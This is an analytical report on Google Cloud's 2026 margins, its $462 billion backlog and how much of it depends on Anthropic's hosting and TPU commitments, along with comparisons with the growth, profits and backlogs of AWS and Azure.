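| Share of Alphabet-level costs charged to Google Cloud | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as reported) | 17.8% | 32.9% | 36.2% |
| Half | 5.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| All | −6.9% | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Charging Cloud nothing for the development of Google's AI models is too generous, because AI solutions, the largest source of Cloud's growth in the first quarter, run on those models. A separate company with the same customers would have to develop such models or pay someone else for them.

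Charging the whole line to Cloud would overstate Cloud's costs, because Google also uses the same models to answer questions in Search, help choose advertisements and run the Gemini app, and would need them even without a cloud business. The line also includes costs that have little to do with AI, such as philanthropy, some legal expenses and fines, and part of the finance and personnel departments, although Alphabet says shared AI research makes up most of it.

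Assigning half of these costs to Google Cloud is only a convenient midpoint. If Alphabet divided them in proportion to revenue, Google Cloud would bear 18% and its first-quarter margin would be 28%. If it divided them in proportion to each segment's contribution to revenue growth, Google Cloud would bear about 40% and its margin would be 22%. Either rule is defensible. One business can use a model without using it up for another, and shared costs of this kind have no uniquely correct division.

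The choice affects the level of the margin much more than its improvement. In every row of the table, the margin rose by 13 to 15 points between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and it rose again by the third quarter, so Google Cloud did become more profitable. Whether it is very or only modestly profitable depends on how these costs are divided, which Alphabet has not published. Including half of them and assuming that servers last three years, for example, lowers the first-quarter margin to about 6%.

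Alphabet's total operating income of $39.7 billion already subtracts these costs, so it is a better basis for judging the investment in AI. But it combines the results of AI with those of an advertising business that was highly profitable long before that investment.

Alphabet also keeps some of the risk of its TPU agreements out of Google Cloud's profit. To support some of these deals, it has promised to cover payments for other companies' data centres if those companies default. Its maximum exposure under all guarantees of this type was $28.4 billion at the end of March, and it agreed to about $15.3 billion more in April. Any gain or loss on them goes into "other income", below operating income. The loss was only $148 million in the first quarter, but a large default would hurt Alphabet's shareholders without changing Google Cloud's reported margin.

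### Gains on shares in other companies

The 81% rise in net income that Alphabet reported in April is weak evidence about whether AI spending pays off, because most of the increase came from a $36.9 billion gain on Alphabet's shares in other companies.

Nearly all of the gain was unrealized, with share sales contributing only $0.5 billion. Alphabet carries its shares in private companies at what it paid for them until a new transaction, such as a funding round, sets a different price. It then adjusts the value and counts the difference as income, even if it has sold nothing. At the end of March, Alphabet valued these holdings, which include a stake in the AI company Anthropic, at $101.3 billion. It had revalued $73.6 billion of them during the quarter.

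The gain added $28.7 billion to net income after tax. Without it, net income would have been $33.9 billion. The first quarter of 2025 included a smaller gain of $9.8 billion before tax. If both gains were taxed at the same rate, net income excluding them rose about 26%, close to the 30% rise in operating income.

Later results show how little the two measures of profit have to do with each other.

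| Alphabet in 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income, change on a year earlier | +30% | +30% | +30% |
| Other income, $ billion | 37.7 | 98.0 | −8.2 |
| Net income, change on a year earlier | +81% | +298% | −24% |

In July Alphabet (2026) reported other income of $98.0 billion, again mainly from unrealised gains. Most of this income came from its stake in the rocket company SpaceX, according to Ortutay's *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (2026). The second-quarter rise of 298% refers to net income available to common stockholders. In the third quarter the SpaceX stake lost value, and Alphabet recorded a net loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. The loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls*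 (2026).

The 24% fall reported in October was for a quarter when Google Cloud's operating income more than tripled, so neither that fall nor the 81% rise reported in April is good evidence of whether AI spending is paying off. Alphabet's operating income is a better guide, but its 30% rise in the third quarter of 2026 was measured against a quarter in which a European antitrust fine had cost the company $3.5 billion. Without that fine, the rise would have been about 17%.

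## Signed contracts: the $462 billion backlog and its dependence on Anthropic

Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts rose from about $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $462 billion at the end of March 2026. Unlike revenue and profit, which cover sales already made, the backlog is evidence about sales in later years, when most of the new data centres will be running. It was perhaps the most reassuring figure in the April results for investors who doubted that Alphabet would find customers for all its new capacity.

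Much of the increase seems to have come from one customer, Anthropic, which rents large amounts of computing from Google. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models, which compete with Google's Gemini. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and has promised it more money on certain conditions. A large part of the backlog therefore depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, which comes partly from Google.

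### How a contract becomes revenue

A contract enters the backlog when the customer signs it, often long before the customer pays. Only firm commitments count, so a business that uses Google Cloud from month to month adds nothing to the backlog, however much it spends. As Google delivers the service, it moves the matching amount from the backlog to revenue.

The change in the backlog gives a rough range for the value of new contracts. If none of a quarter's revenue came out of the backlog, new contracts equalled the increase in the backlog. If all of it did, they equalled the increase plus the revenue. (Both calculations assume that no customer cancelled.)

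| 2026, $ billion | Backlog at end of quarter | Increase | Revenue in the quarter | Implied new contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 462 | 222 | 20.0 | 222–242 |
| Q2 | 514 | 52 | 24.8 | 52–77 |
| Q3 | about 520–550 | 6–36 | 30.7 | 6–67 |

The third-quarter backlog is approximate. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts it at 3.7 trillion yuan, and the dollar range allows for exchange rates between 6.7 and 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

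Customers signed at least $11 of new contracts for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, but only $2 or $3 in the second. The backlog kept growing, but the jump reported in April was exceptional and did not start a trend.

Ashkenazi expected just over half of the $462 billion to become revenue within 24 months. That is a little over $231 billion by the end of March 2028, or an average of $29 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's revenue in the first quarter was $20 billion, so this schedule implied fast growth even if Google signed no new contracts. Revenue had passed $30 billion by the third quarter. Some of that came from newer contracts and from customers without contracts, but Google was delivering computing on the scale the schedule required.

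On the April call, Alphabet attributed the jump to demand for its enterprise AI products and to the inclusion of TPU hardware sales, but did not say how much each contributed. A contract to sell TPU systems adds to the backlog just as a rental contract does, but the buyers do not have to order more afterwards.

The backlog also measures revenue before the heavy spending needed to earn it. The three-year contract for the invented $600 server adds $750 to the backlog but brings in only $480 after running costs. That is $120 less than the server cost, so the company needs another customer in the fourth year to recover the rest. Contracts that last as long as the equipment are much better evidence of a payoff. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked in April how far Alphabet's planned capex would go towards serving the backlog. Ashkenazi replied that the company was increasing capex to meet demand and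 would give a figure for 2027 later.

### How much of the backlog is Anthropic's

Six days after the April results, the technology news site The Information cited one unnamed person in reporting that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated the claim, along with the site's conclusion that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of Google's backlog. According to The Decoder, The Information also attributed about half of the combined $2 trillion backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to Anthropic and OpenAI.

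More detail came out on 26 October, when Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that American companies file before offering shares to the public, was published. The company amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes two separate commitments involving Google. One is a hosting contract with a minimum of about $114.5 billion through July 2033. The other is for further computing on TPUs, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031, for which Anthropic expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion. Google will supply only part of that capacity.

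The first amendment raised the hosting minimum to $121.3 billion. The contract began in April 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The two companies had signed it in March, just in time for the backlog Alphabet reported in April.

| Commitment | Total, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by The Information in May | 200 | Five years | 40 |
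| Hosting minimum, as of 26 October | 114.5 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 15.6 |
| Hosting minimum, as of 2 November | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Estimate for further TPU capacity | 125–150 | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not known |

The $200 billion and $121.3 billion figures could both be right. A contract minimum is the least that Anthropic must pay, and The Information's source may have been describing what Anthropic expected to spend. The companies amended the contract after March, so the minimum may have been different in May. The $200 billion may also have combined the hosting contract with part of the later TPU capacity. Given October's minimum, that would require Google to supply about $85 billion of the extra capacity, or 57% to 68% of it. Zinner found nothing in the prospectus showing whether the two figures cover the same agreements, so does not treat the lower one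 as a correction.

Anthropic's share of the March backlog is therefore uncertain. It was 43% if the backlog contained the full $200 billion, and about 25% if it contained only the hosting contract at October's minimum.

Ashkenazi's 24-month schedule makes it unlikely that the backlog also contained all of the later TPU capacity. Suppliers will deliver that capacity from 2028, so almost none of it could become revenue by March 2028. If the backlog included it at the low estimate of $125 billion, plus the $114.5 billion hosting contract, all other contracts would total only $222.5 billion. Hosting would supply about $31 billion of the $231 billion due within 24 months if Anthropic pays at an even rate, so Google would have to earn the other $200 billion from those other contracts. At the high estimate of $150 billion, they would be too small to cover it. Either most of the later capacity was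 outside the March backlog, or Anthropic will pay for hosting much faster than an even rate. The schedule can't show whether the 25% share or the 43% share is correct, because both fit it comfortably.

Some of Anthropic's demand may also reach Google through other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the company's lenders. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Google counts such purchases among its TPU sales, it would depend on Anthropic more than their direct contracts suggest.

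Alphabet never names Anthropic in its 2026 filings and refers only to "a private company", according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. The hosting minimum of about $16.5 billion a year is only about 4% of Alphabet's total revenue, but a much larger share of Google Cloud's.

#### What Anthropic owes if it uses less

Anthropic must pay the hosting minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If it bought only $90 billion of computing by July 2033, it would owe Google the remaining $31.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave early only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Google has to deliver the capacity before it can earn the revenue.

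These terms are strong because the contract runs for more than seven years, longer than the six-year life Alphabet assumes for its servers. Any server Google installs for Anthropic before August 2027 will reach the end of that life by the time the contract expires. If Anthropic pays in full, Google will not need to find a second customer for those machines.

Google also looks better placed than some other suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in early 2027. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would presumably give up that capacity before paying Google for unused machines.

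A contract can't protect Google if a customer runs out of money, though. Google might then accept smaller payments, since it would own shares in the struggling company and would have to find new users for many servers at once. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion in early November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google's $121.3 billion is less than a seventh of that, so Google is one of many suppliers that Anthropic has to pay.

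### How much Anthropic added to the $20 billion quarter

The new hosting contract began in April, after the first quarter ended, so it contributed nothing to the $20 billion in revenue. But Anthropic was already a customer, and The Information attributed most of Google Cloud's 63% growth to Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's computing costs make that claim hard to believe. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's second-quarter computing costs at $5.6 billion. Zinner puts the first half's costs at 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic divided that among several suppliers, including Amazon. Even if Anthropic had paid all of it to Google, and had paid Google nothing a year earlier, that would account for 44% of Google Cloud's $7.8 billion growth. The claim could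 be true only if Google also counted a large amount of Claude sales to its own cloud customers as revenue.

Anthropic's entire computing bill of $3.4 billion equaled 17% of Google Cloud's revenue in the April results, so the part paid to Google must have been smaller. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing, equal to 32% of Google Cloud's revenue, but about $5.0 billion of that was for expensive short-term capacity. If Google supplied none of that capacity, Anthropic's computing payments made up at most 16% of Google Cloud's revenue. With or without the short-term capacity, Google Cloud relied on Anthropic much less for its current sales than for the growth in its backlog.

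### Money that flows both ways

In March 2026, the month of the hosting contract, Google also agreed to buy about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030 if it meets targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months and conditions in certain contracts with other computing suppliers. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past, but it had drawn none of this additional money by the end of June. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that the public version of the agreement blacks out the targets.

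Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Any purchase would reduce the $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google's ownership is capped at 14.99%, though it can waive the cap.

Critics call arrangements like this circular, because a supplier gives a customer money that the customer can spend on the supplier's products. Suppose the invented cloud company already owns four of its $600 servers. It could rent them to a bank for a year, or it could buy $1,000 of shares in an AI start-up that then spends the money renting the same four servers.

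| One year, four servers | Rented to the bank | Rented to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Operating income | 240 | 240 |
| Free cash flow | 640 | 640 |
| Cash spent on shares | 0 | 1,000 |
| Change in cash | 640 | −360 |

The first three rows are the same in both cases. Even free cash flow is the same, because it subtracts capex but not purchases of shares. If the start-up signs for two more years, the company can also add $2,000 to its backlog, even though the start-up doesn't yet have the money to pay for those years.

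The company's real gain depends on how the start-up does. If the start-up spends the year building a product that sells well, it can pay later rent from its own sales, and the shares may be worth far more than $1,000. If the start-up fails, the company will have reported a profit of $240 but actually given away a year's use of four servers and spent $360 running them.

Google's real investment is small next to what Anthropic owes it. The $10 billion would cover about seven months of the hosting minimum. Adding the full $20 billion would bring the total to $30 billion, about a quarter of the $121.3 billion, so at least three quarters must come from elsewhere. Nobody can trace individual dollars, because Anthropic can spend Google's money on Amazon's servers or on salaries and pay Google with money from other investors.

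Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 in a round led by four investment firms, and about $125 billion in total, according to Sacra. Google's March purchase was about 8% of that total, so the circular-financing argument explains only a small part of the backlog if it refers to Google's money alone. The argument is more serious if it covers all investors, because money from any of them can make a customer look stronger than its business is. Anthropic can keep its promises to Google until 2033 only if its own customers eventually pay it enough to cover them.

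### Whether Anthropic's sales can pay the bill

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing costs were about twice its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion, well above the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure, including computing for research.

| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
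| Those costs as a share of revenue | about 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating income | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

This is a good answer to the simple form of the circular argument. Even after its other expenses, Anthropic's sales could have covered most of what it paid for computing in the third quarter, so it was not relying mainly on Google's investment.

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77% while its revenue rose by 47%, and it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed the $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. That charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its much larger net losses are poor evidence about its ability to pay, because they come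 mostly from an increase in the value of notes that Amazon can convert into shares.

Anthropic can defer paying some of its computing costs, which eases the pressure on its cash now but adds to what it owes later. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting.

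#### How much growth the commitments require

Anthropic's computing bill will also be far larger in later years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total due before the end of 2030 is $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year if the period starts in October 2026.

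Anthropic's other costs, excluding the donation charge, were running at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. If they stayed at that level, which is optimistic for a growing company, Anthropic would need about $129 billion a year in total. It had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, according to Sean. Spread evenly until the end of 2030, that would cover about $35 billion a year and leave about $94 billion a year for customers to pay.

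Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. It would therefore have to average about 39% more over the next four years, unless the company raised more money or cancelled some capacity. That is not a demanding target for a business that had just grown by 47% in three months. But if revenue stopped growing and Anthropic raised no more money, it would run out well before the hosting contract ended.

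Prices matter as much as the number of customers. If competition had forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 42%, and customers had used the models as before, its third-quarter revenue would only just have covered its computing costs. Lower prices would probably attract more use, but serving that use takes more computing. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic has deployed $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating free cash flow overall.

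#### Customers who can leave

Anthropic is committed to Google until 2033, but most of its own customers are hardly committed to it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of these businesses can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice.

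At the end of June, Anthropic had a backlog of about $10.8 billion, equal to about 9% of its $121.3 billion minimum commitment to Google. Google has a firm contract with one large company, but Anthropic has to pay it largely from sales that its customers have not yet agreed to make. The backlog therefore gives Google legal certainty about more than seven years of payments, but most of the uncertainty about demand remains.

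Anthropic depends less on a handful of customers than Google's backlog does. Its five largest customers supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the 12 months to September. Losing one large customer would hurt Anthropic, but only a broad fall in demand or prices would put its payments to Google at risk.

#### Sales through cloud marketplaces

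Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud marketplaces where their customers can buy other firms' software and AI models. These marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Marketplace sales can make Google's cloud business look larger than the demand behind it, though they are not circular financing if the buyer is an outside business that wants to use Claude. Suppose a retailer pays $100 for Claude through Google's marketplace. Google keeps $15 and passes $85 to Anthropic, which spends $50 of it on Google's servers. Google's revenue is $65 if it records only its commission and the server rental, but $150 if it records the full sale price and the rental, even though the retailer spent only $100.

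The backlog can have a similar problem. Cloud companies often let customers count marketplace purchases towards their spending commitments. If the retailer has promised to spend $100 with Google and uses it to buy Claude, that $100 is already in Google's backlog. Anthropic's promise to spend $50 on the servers that run Claude is also in the backlog, even though the retailer's money pays for both. Without a breakdown from Google, outsiders can't tell how much of the $462 billion overlaps.

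Forlini reports that the cloud companies are also Anthropic's customers, using its models in their own businesses and products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore be its investors, suppliers, distributors, customers and competitors at the same time. Revenue from their own use is weaker evidence of independent demand than revenue from a retailer or a hospital. But if most marketplace buyers are outside businesses, Anthropic's sales through the marketplaces are no less real, though they make it more dependent on the cloud companies for distribution.

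### Whether the customers gain enough to keep paying

The backlog ultimately depends on whether AI is worth its price to the businesses that use it. The best evidence in Anthropic's filings that it is worth the price is that these businesses keep spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, which means that customers who were already buying a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, including those who had cut back or left.

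The number of large customers also grew quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, up from just over 500 in February. By the end of September, more than 1,900 had each spent over $1 million in the previous 12 months, a stricter measure because one busy month is not enough to qualify.

Most of Anthropic's customers could have left at short notice, but as a group they greatly increased their use. Their spending is therefore better evidence of value than payments under a five-year contract, which a customer has to keep making even if the product is disappointing. It is also better evidence than the prospectus's case studies of Walmart, PayPal and other companies, since a seller naturally chooses its successes.

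Still, spending shows only that customers expect a benefit. Some companies are experimenting, and some may be buying AI because they fear falling behind their competitors. The 900% retention rate is also weak evidence about later customers, because it covers only customers who had adopted Claude by September 2025, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion. Those early customers may well have had the most to gain. Many also started with small trials, and spending can rise ninefold much more easily from a trial than from an established budget.

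Larger AI bills also need larger benefits to justify them. Suppose a company pays a programmer $200,000 a year and spends another $5,000 on AI for them. The AI pays for itself if it makes the programmer's work worth 2.5% more. If the AI bill grows ninefold to $45,000, the work has to be worth 22.5% more. That may be easy where an AI agent can do much of a programmer's job, and impossible where it only helps draft emails.

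Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can quickly become expensive for companies that do not manage their use, and reports that some organisations have already cut back. Forrester does not say how many, and the retention figure implies that far more money came from customers who were increasing their use. But those that cut back may be the first to have carefully compared the cost with the benefit.

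Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with non-cancellable minimum payments. A company that signs one must believe AI will still be worth paying for several years from now, so these contracts are a better test of lasting demand than a surge in monthly use. At the end of June, these contracts and Anthropic's other firm commitments totaled $10.8 billion, slightly less than it earned in the previous three months.

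## Azure and AWS: whether rivals' results show the same thing

Amazon and Microsoft reported results on the same evening as Alphabet, and growth at their cloud businesses also sped up. Revenue at AWS, the largest of the three clouds, rose 28% to $37.6 billion, and Azure's revenue rose 40%. Google Cloud's April results were part of an industry-wide rise in demand for computing, although Google grew the fastest.

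The rivals' results are weaker evidence that AI spending pays off. AWS's profit margin fell over the year, and Microsoft did not publish one for Azure. Much of the three companies' contracted future revenue also depends on the same two customers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why the growth rates are hard to compare

Microsoft (2026) reported that Azure grew 40% in dollars and 39% at constant exchange rates, and news reports have used both figures. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew 28% on both measures, its fastest growth in 15 quarters.

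These rates are not directly comparable with Google Cloud's 63%, because the three businesses sell different things. Google Cloud includes Workspace, its slower-growing office software, whereas Azure excludes Microsoft's office software and AWS sells little. Google's growth would be even further ahead if only computing services were compared.

Microsoft also changed what it counts as Azure in September 2026, when it moved some services for software developers, security teams and healthcare companies into other categories (eWeek, *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*, 2026). This made little difference to the growth rate. Azure grew by 42% in the June quarter on the new definition, compared with the 43% on the old one that Quartz (2026) reported in July.

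The size of each business matters more. AWS's revenue was $29.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and Google Cloud's was $12.3 billion, so an extra billion dollars of sales added about three percentage points to AWS's growth rate and eight to Google Cloud's.

### The comparison in dollars

In April Microsoft did not publish Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars, but figures it released later imply about $26 billion for the March quarter. Azure's revenue was $101.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, including $29.4 billion in the final quarter. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports the results for the September quarter of 2026, and 48% growth to $33.2 billion implies revenue of about $22.4 billion a year earlier. That leaves about $50 billion for the December and March quarters combined. If revenue rose steadily, about $26 billion of that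 came in the March quarter.

| $ billion | Q1 2026 revenue | Added in a year | Growth | Q3 2026 revenue | Added in a year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 37.6 | 8.3 | 28% | 46.0 | 13.0 | 39% |
| Azure | about 26 | about 7.4 | 40% | 33.2 | 10.8 | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 20.0 | 7.8 | 63% | 30.7 | 15.5 | 103% |
| All three | about 84 | about 23.5 | 39% | 109.9 | 39.3 | 56% |

The three clouds added similar amounts of revenue in the year to March 2026. Google Cloud added slightly less than AWS, even though its growth rate was more than twice as high. An investor who compared only the percentages in April would have greatly overestimated Google's lead.

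Google Cloud then caught up with AWS in the amount of revenue added year over year. The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026) puts AWS's revenue for the June quarter at $42.2 billion, up $11.3 billion from a year earlier. Google Cloud added $11.2 billion in the same period. By the third quarter, it was adding $2.5 billion more than AWS, but its figure included sales of complete TPU systems, which Google records all at once. If those sales came to $2.5 billion or more, the rest of Google Cloud added no more revenue than AWS did.

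AWS's growth also accelerated mostly after April. Its revenue rose by 6% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then by 12% in the next quarter. In July, Amazon reported annual AWS growth of 37% (Amazon, 2026), and in October it reported 39.3% (Amazon, 2026).

### Rising demand or a larger share for Google

Google Cloud's revenue grew partly because demand rose across the industry and partly because Google took a larger share of that demand. The three clouds' combined revenue rose by about 39% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, Google Cloud would have added $4.8 billion, but it grew faster than its rivals and added another $3.0 billion. In the third quarter, the combined growth rate was 56%. Google Cloud would have added $8.4 billion at that rate, and it added $7.1 billion more.

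| Share of the three clouds' revenue | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Azure | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Google Cloud | 20% | 24% | 28% |

These are shares of three companies' combined sales, so they leave out Oracle, the Chinese cloud companies and smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. Google's share is also a little too high because its revenue includes Workspace.

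Rising demand explains most of Google Cloud's growth in the April results and a little over half by October. AWS lost the most share, but its growth sped up in every quarter, so Google seems to have won a larger part of the new business without taking away much existing business.

Google may have won some of its new cloud business because it had machines available. When every supplier is short of capacity, a customer who cannot get enough chips from Azure may go to Google without preferring Google's products. Google's larger share is therefore weak evidence of what customers will choose once Google, Azure and AWS all have spare capacity. That matters for Alphabet because it will still be depreciating the servers it bought for those customers.

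### Profit at AWS and the missing margin at Azure

AWS is a better comparison than Azure for Google Cloud's profit because Amazon publishes AWS's operating income every quarter. In the first quarter, AWS had operating income of $14.2 billion, more than twice Google Cloud's.

| | AWS, Q1 2026 | Google Cloud, Q1 2026 | AWS, Q3 2026 | Google Cloud, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 37.7% | 32.9% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
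| Margin a year earlier | 39.5% | 17.8% | 34.6% | 23.7% |
| Operating income kept from each added dollar of revenue | 31 cents | 57 cents | 49 cents | 48 cents |

AWS's margin fell by almost two percentage points in the year to March 2026 because its costs grew by 32%, faster than its revenue. Google Cloud's margin rose by 15 points. This suggests that much of Google Cloud's improvement came from its own circumstances, chiefly that it was spreading its staff costs over far more revenue. AWS was already large, so it had less to gain from this. AWS's results are more consistent than Google Cloud's with the theory that AI makes cloud computing less profitable.

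By October, AWS and Google Cloud looked much more alike. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives AWS's third-quarter operating income as $17.77 billion, up 55% on a year earlier. At both clouds, nearly half of each added dollar of revenue became operating income, even though Amazon depreciates some of its servers over five years and Google over six. These results are better evidence than the April figures that AI growth can be profitable, at least while computing is scarce and most of the depreciation on the new machines is still to come.

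A single quarter's margin is not very reliable evidence, though. AWS's margin fell from 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32.9% in the second, then climbed for the next three quarters. The margin it reported in April 2026 was lower than the first of those figures but higher than the second, so an investor would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which quarter they compared it with.

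Azure's results show that customers are buying more computing, but not whether Microsoft sells it at a profit. Microsoft publishes a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, a wider group of products that includes its office software, but no gross or operating margin for Azure alone.

### What each company disclosed about AI revenue

Microsoft gave the clearest figure. On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said its AI business was earning revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, up 123%. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with about $4.1 billion a year earlier. The total covers AI products across the company, so it is not a subset of Azure's revenue, but readers can calculate the starting amount, which they can't do from Google's "nearly 800%" growth.

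Most of that business depends on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings published in August. If the same 70% applied in April, all other customers were paying Microsoft about $11 billion a year for AI, which is a large business but less than a third of the headline figure.

Amazon's April release gave no dollar total for AI revenue. The nearest figure was for its chip business, which was earning more than $20 billion a year and growing by over 100%. That business includes Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, but also Graviton, a general-purpose processor that many customers use for ordinary computing.

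Amazon also reported that customers' spending on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models from several developers, grew by 170% in three months. In October it said that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, while the number of tokens Bedrock processed for all customers had grown nearly 17-fold. These two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that use is growing much faster than revenue at AWS, as it is at Google. Without starting amounts, neither figure shows how much of AWS's growth came from AI.

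### Capacity limits at the three clouds

Microsoft, like Google, had more demand than it could serve. It had expected capacity to catch up by June 2026, but in April its executives moved that date to around the end of the year, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On the July call, Microsoft said it had added 31 data centres in the quarter and 88 in the fiscal year. Demand still exceeded capacity at the end of June.

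The delay could mean that demand grew faster than Microsoft expected, or that Microsoft was slow to get new machines running. Azure's faster growth in the next two quarters fits the first explanation better, but a backlog of finished equipment coming into service would also have sped up growth.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a similar shortage in October. He said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That is about 2.25 million chips a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million-plus that Amazon received in the 12 months before its April results, though each newer chip can do more computation.

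Shortages reported by three suppliers are stronger evidence of demand than a shortage reported by one, because a planning mistake at Google becomes a less likely explanation. But if customers are asking several suppliers for the same capacity, the three shortages partly reflect the same demand.

### How much of the backlogs comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Signed contracts grew quickly at all three companies. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 99% in a year to $627 billion in March 2026, according to *Microsoft reports 23% increase in net income for Q3 FY26 to $31.8bn* (Swagath, 2026). This figure covers office software and other business products as well as Azure, so it is not directly comparable with Google Cloud's $462 billion. AWS's backlog reached $578 billion in September, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October call. It had been $200 billion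 a year earlier, according to *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* (Constellation Research).

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft had earned none of that by March, the contract made up 40% of its backlog and 80% of the backlog's $312 billion growth over the year. OpenAI's actual shares were probably somewhat lower because it was using Azure throughout, though its older contracts would raise them. Google's backlog had grown in much the same way, through one very large contract with an AI developer.

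Without another contract of that size, Microsoft's backlog stopped growing. It was $678 billion in June, according to Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)*, and $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. New contracts were adding only about as much to the backlog as Microsoft earned from old ones.

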